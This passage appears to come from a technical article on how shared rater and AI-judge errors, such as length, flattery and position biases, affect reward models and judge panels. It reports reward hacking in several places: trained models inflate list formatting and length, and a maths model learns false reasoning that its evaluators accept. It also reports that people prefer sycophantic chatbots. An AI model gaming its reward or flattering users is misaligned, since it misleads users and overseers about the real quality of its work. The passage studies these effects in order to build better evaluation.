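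Choosing C over A raises the smallest group's rating by 3 points and lowers the largest group's by 4. Whether this is justified depends on what the ratings represent. C is easy to defend if a 2 means that the response contains dangerous advice for people with a certain illness, but it is a poor choice for nearly everyone if a 2 means that those people dislike the tone. A calibrated set of reward functions would keep all three responses, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because each is some group's favourite. That helps only if the developer can match users to responses.

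### When a single average is enough

A single average is simple and easy to audit because anyone with the votes can recompute it. The alternatives require further choices about penalties, thresholds or groups, and each choice can change the winner. Averaging also makes good use of small data sets because every vote contributes to the same estimate.

A reward model works best when one response is clearly better. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three people to estimate how many out of ten people would prefer each response in 150 pairs. They compared the average estimates with the predictions of a widely used reward model. For prompts with one correct answer, the predicted share was off by 16 percentage points on average, and the correlation between predictions and estimates was 0.80. For prompts with several good answers, the average error was 26 points and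 the correlation was 0.57. The sample is small, and the three people were guessing what others would prefer, but the difference is in the expected direction.

The same study found that a modest change to a single reward can help. Padmakumar and colleagues had a language model vote ten times on each training pair and required a larger gap between the pair's scores when the votes agreed. The correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 for prompts with one. But repeated votes by one language model are a weak substitute for different people's opinions, and when real votes are available, a soft label serves a similar purpose.

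A developer can therefore start with a single average and check how much each group loses under it. Using a sample with several ratings per response and known rater groups, the developer compares each group's rating of the chosen response with its rating of the response it likes best. In the example, the group of 30% loses 2 points when A is chosen, and the group of 10% loses 3. Losses of that size justify looking at what those users object to. If every group loses only a few tenths of a point, a more complicated reward is unlikely to be worth the extra data and training.

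## Errors that raters share, and panels of AI judges

Averaging reduces errors only when raters make different ones. If one rater scores a response too high and another scores it too low, their errors partly cancel. If every rater adds half a point for a pleasing format, the average is half a point too high, however large the panel is.

In the running example, an error of this kind counts as part of the variance of 0.30 for item quality. Suppose only 0.20 of that variance is true quality, and the other 0.10 comes from a shared liking for long answers that is unrelated to how good they are. With n random raters per response, the error variance of the mean is then:

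0.10 + 0.70/n

| Raters per response | Error that shrinks | Shared error | Reliability | Share of variance from true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Reliability rises towards 1 because the average settles on the pool's opinion. A third of the variance in that opinion is error, so the last column never rises above 0.67.

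### Biases that many raters share

Researchers have measured the preference for longer answers most often, and its size varies widely. In the human comparisons that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen responses averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, a difference of less than 2%. AI judges can react much more strongly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied AI judges of medical answers. Among answers to the same question ranked by the same judge, doubling the length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, and about three places better in six-turn conversations. The analysis controlled for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared, but longer answers may have contained more useful information.

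Some of the preference for longer responses is legitimate. According to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 24% of participants asked a chatbot at least once for a longer or more detailed response, and 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter responses gave length less weight in their ratings. But length can also distract raters from what matters. In the clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), winning responses were systematically longer, and responses with higher Bradley–Terry scores tended to do worse on safety-critical criteria.

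People also reward agreement. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the answers of a sycophantic chatbot, one that affirms the user's views, 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic one, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often felt that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

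Individual raters differ in how much they like length or flattery. Averaging removes those differences and keeps the pool's average preference.

### Why training finds shared errors

Choosing the response with the highest score also favours responses with large errors. Suppose the company in the example generates 16 responses and scores each with an unlimited number of raters. The winner scores 0.97 above average, but a third of that, 0.32, is error from the raters' preference for longer responses. With 1,000 responses, the winner scores about 1.77 above average, of which 0.59 is error.

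Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general limit for errors whose extremes are no more common than in a normal distribution. If v is the error variance that remains after averaging, the best-scoring of K responses is overrated on average by at most:

√(2v × ln K)

With v = 0.10, the limit is 0.74 for 16 responses and 1.18 for 1,000. An error that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally is in addition to this limit, but it doesn't affect which response scores highest.

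In this example, true quality still rises as the company generates more responses, because long answers and good answers are equally easy to find. Reinforcement learning can go further wrong because it changes the model, which may start producing responses unlike any that the raters judged. A feature that was rare in the comparisons can spread to most of the output, and true quality may not rise with the reward.

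Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share, so a developer needs outside information about quality. For example, if every judge adds one point for a numbered list, the scores are the same as if lists really made responses one point better. Afrin and Shihab also show that disagreement between judges measures only the part of the error that averaging removes or reduces. Judges can therefore agree closely while sharing a large error, and their average can be accurate even when they disagree widely.

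### The effective number of raters

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys converts shared error into a number of raters. If k raters have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of φ, the error variance of their mean is (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times that of one rater. With independent errors it would be 1/k. The panel is therefore worth this many independent raters:

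effective number of raters = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

In the example, the total error variance is 0.80, of which two raters share 0.10, so φ is 0.125. Even with this weak correlation, ten raters are worth only 10/2.125 = 4.7 independent ones, and no panel from this pool can be worth more than 1/0.125 = 8.

Among AI judges the correlation can be much higher. For nine judges with φ = 0.391, the formula gives:

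9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Five such judges are worth 1.95 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be worth 2.56.

### Nine AI judges

These figures come from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, May 2026). The nine judges were language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The pairs came from ChaosNLI, which has 100 human votes on each item, and Kohli treated the majority vote as the correct answer. Kohli repeated the test on two more ChaosNLI sets and on RewardBench.

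| Test | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Majority if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (main test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The last column is calculated with the same logic as the earlier majority calculation, using each judge's own error rates on items of similar difficulty. In the main test, all nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items and were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%), whereas independent judges would almost never all make the same mistake.

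Ambiguous items explain only part of this. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where people disagreed most. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 effective votes. New wording, a different answer order and more random sampling hardly changed the result. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike, with 1.94 effective votes and an accuracy of 69.2%.

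Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different families and about 0.44 between judges from the same family. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number fell to 1.93.

More sophisticated ways of weighting the judges helped little. Weights based on each judge's accuracy, which require known answers, raised the main result from 72.0% to 72.2%. Dawid–Skene, which estimates accuracy from agreement, lowered it to 70.7%. It did best on AlphaNLI, where it closed about a tenth of the gap between the majority vote's actual accuracy and the accuracy it would have if the judges' errors were independent. Weights based on the correlations between judges raised accuracy on RewardBench to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI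 to 86.2%, so a developer couldn't rely on them.

### The comparison with people

Kohli also reports that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. Kohli simulated these human panels by drawing ten votes per item at random from the pooled human votes, then applied the same formula. This is a fair model of raters newly drawn for each item, but the simulated panels had ten members instead of nine. With the same correlations, nine human votes would be worth 3.9 to 5.5.

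The choice of standard matters more, because the human majority defines the correct answer. If most people share a misconception, those who hold it are scored as correct and an AI judge that doesn't is scored as wrong. The comparison shows that people depart from the human majority more independently of one another than AI judges do, but it doesn't measure errors that most people share, such as a liking for flattery.

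### The average judge and the best judge

According to Kohli, Verga and colleagues proposed a panel of smaller, diverse models in 2024 and found that it outperformed single large judges on six data sets. Kohli notes that they compared the panel with the average individual judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

The two results are compatible. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the majority beat the average judge by 4.5 percentage points but only matched the best one. Developers often don't know which judge is best. To find out, they need items with known answers, and the judge that scores highest on a small sample may have done so partly by luck. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) defends panels for these reasons, but acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when members differ greatly in strength.

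A panel can outperform each of its members even when it is worth only a few independent votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a project on labelling products for online shops, found this with a panel of 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel worth about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, a larger difference than Kohli found. For that project, adding a new family was worth more than adding a new prompt.

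### Tests with stronger judges

Newer models haven't removed the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, repeated the ChaosNLI test with 32 judges, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. By the same formula, the 32 judges together were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes.

Li and colleagues also measured how well the panel reproduces the split in human opinion, which matters more for soft labels. They compared the panel's vote shares on each item with the human ones, then calculated how many randomly drawn human votes would come equally close. The panel was equivalent to 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 human votes on the three ChaosNLI sets, and a similar panel judging whether online comments were toxic was equivalent to 1.5. If extra judges had the same average error and correlation, a panel of unlimited size would be equivalent to only 2.4 to 4.0 human votes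 on the ChaosNLI sets.

The choice of members made more difference. Li and colleagues began with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two of them. In all eight cases, they found a panel that had more varied errors and was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate. The judges they removed ranked between 1st and 6th in accuracy, and their replacements between 15th and 32nd. The gain came from dropping accurate judges that duplicated one another. But Li and colleagues selected and tested these panels on the same items, so the gains on new items may be smaller.

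Judges with different designs can also make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed list of answers. They took Jev's 84 most confident errors on graded criteria, such as the quality of an essay's grammar. The three language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%), compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies repeated it 94.8% of the time. Taking the median verdict was never significantly better than using the most accurate single judge.

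Some of these errors may reflect doubtful labels. Among items that several people had rated, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch also suggest that human raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions.

### A fixed panel or AI judges in general

A panel's reliability also depends on whether the developer treats its models as a fixed measuring instrument, to be reused unchanged, or as a sample of the AI judges that could have done the work. A model's particular reactions to certain texts are part of what a fixed panel measures, but they count as error if the panel is a sample, because other models would react differently.

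Kishore illustrates this with the simulated data described earlier, so the numbers demonstrate the arithmetic and are no evidence about real models. The variance between texts is 1.089, and the variance of the models' particular reactions is 0.154. Averaging over three models reduces the second figure to 0.051. With four wordings of the instructions and one run each, the remaining error that affects the ranking is 0.028. The two reliabilities are:

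three models as a sample: 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.051 + 0.028) = 0.93

three models as the instrument: (1.089 + 0.051) / (1.089 + 0.051 + 0.028) = 0.98

The higher figure is enough if a developer only wants to know whether the same three models would rank the texts the same way again. To claim that other capable AI judges would agree, the developer needs the lower figure, and even that assumes the three models are a random sample of such judges.

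Both figures count errors that all the models share as signal. Kishore built a length bias into all the AI scores, which raised the variance between texts, so the panel looked more reliable.

### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also average several reward models trained on the same votes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how far this prevents reward hacking. For each of three tasks, they fine-tuned 25 reward models, five from each of five separately pretrained language models.

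Separate pretraining made the ensembles more useful. The researchers used the largest of these reward models to pick the best of several summaries. Summaries picked by an ensemble of five separately pretrained models beat the original model's summaries 90% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The rate was 87.3% for five models that shared their pretraining and 85.3% for single models.

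Reinforcement learning still exploited errors that all five reward models shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a model to write helpful answers, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in average length, and the longest passage copied from the original grew from 28 to 49 characters.

These errors had different origins. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference. But the raters showed no preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. The reward models had apparently all learned to favour lists from the same data. An ensemble can therefore reproduce the raters' shared errors and also introduce new ones that its reward models have in common.

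*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models protects against reward hacking when the models are unbiased, but notes that models built from the same base may share errors that averaging can't remove. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems using rewards from several AI evaluators. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. The model had learned patterns of false reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted.

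Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Choosing by the average of all five gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with about 7% for a single judge. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 36.7% of the problems, so averaging achieved only a small part of the possible gain. No weighting rule clearly beat the plain average.

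### Checking for shared errors

If a developer can check a response against facts, they should do so before adding judges. They can run a program against tests or compare a factual claim with a source. AI judges on a panel can agree because they all missed the same false claims, so *JuryProbe* (2026) sends the panel's riskier approvals to a fact check. It saves money by checking only those.

Contradictions can reveal shared errors even when the correct answers aren't known. If two models both accept two statements that can't both be true, they share at least one error. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses such cases to calculate a lower bound on shared error. But a consistent misconception produces no contradictions, so a low count doesn't mean the models are right.

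For qualities that no program can test, the developer needs experts to audit a sample of the panel's verdicts. The sample should include unanimous verdicts, because shared errors are hardest to see there. If 9% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, as in Kohli's main test, auditing 200 of them gives an estimate of that rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

When a panel is compared with a single expert, the expert's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole panel. Suppose the shared error variance is 0.10, as in the running example, and the expert's own error variance is 0.20. Even with unlimited raters, the variance of the difference between the panel's average and the expert's score will be 0.30, which overstates the shared error. Afrin and Shihab solve this by using two independent experts. The developer subtracts each expert's scores from the panel's average and calculates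 the covariance of the two sets of differences. The experts' separate errors drop out on average, which leaves 0.10. This method can't detect an error that the experts share with the panel.

To test for a particular bias, the developer can change one feature of a response while keeping the rest the same. This is difficult for length. In the original comparisons for *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of cases, so the votes couldn't distinguish a preference for better outputs from a preference for longer ones. The researchers then collected 300 more judgements from 12 of the raters, using pairs in which a new long version replaced the weaker output. According to the paper, rewriting an output to reach a certain length may also change its quality.

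A developer with human scores can use a simpler test. Kishore subtracted the average human score from the average AI score for each text and checked whether the difference increased with length. In the simulated data, it rose by 0.23 points on a scale from 0 to 5 for each additional standard deviation of length (about 9.5 words). The AI scores still had a correlation of 0.88 with the human scores, high enough to pass the usual check. The test detects only bias that AI judges have beyond that of people, so it misses any preference for length that both share equally.

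If a test finds a length bias, the developer can balance the training data so that preferred responses aren't systematically longer or shorter. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, did this for models that judge legal answers. Their best combination of training data raised accuracy by up to 25.6 percentage points on their benchmark, but that combination also included general examples, so balancing may account for only part of the gain.

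Position bias is easier to test and correct, because swapping two responses changes only their order. Each judge in a panel should get its own random order. Suppose every judge picks the second of two equally good responses 60% of the time. If all nine judges get the same order, the majority picks the second response 73% of the time, so the panel is more biased than its members. With separate random orders, the position bias becomes independent error, and the majority is equally likely to pick either response.
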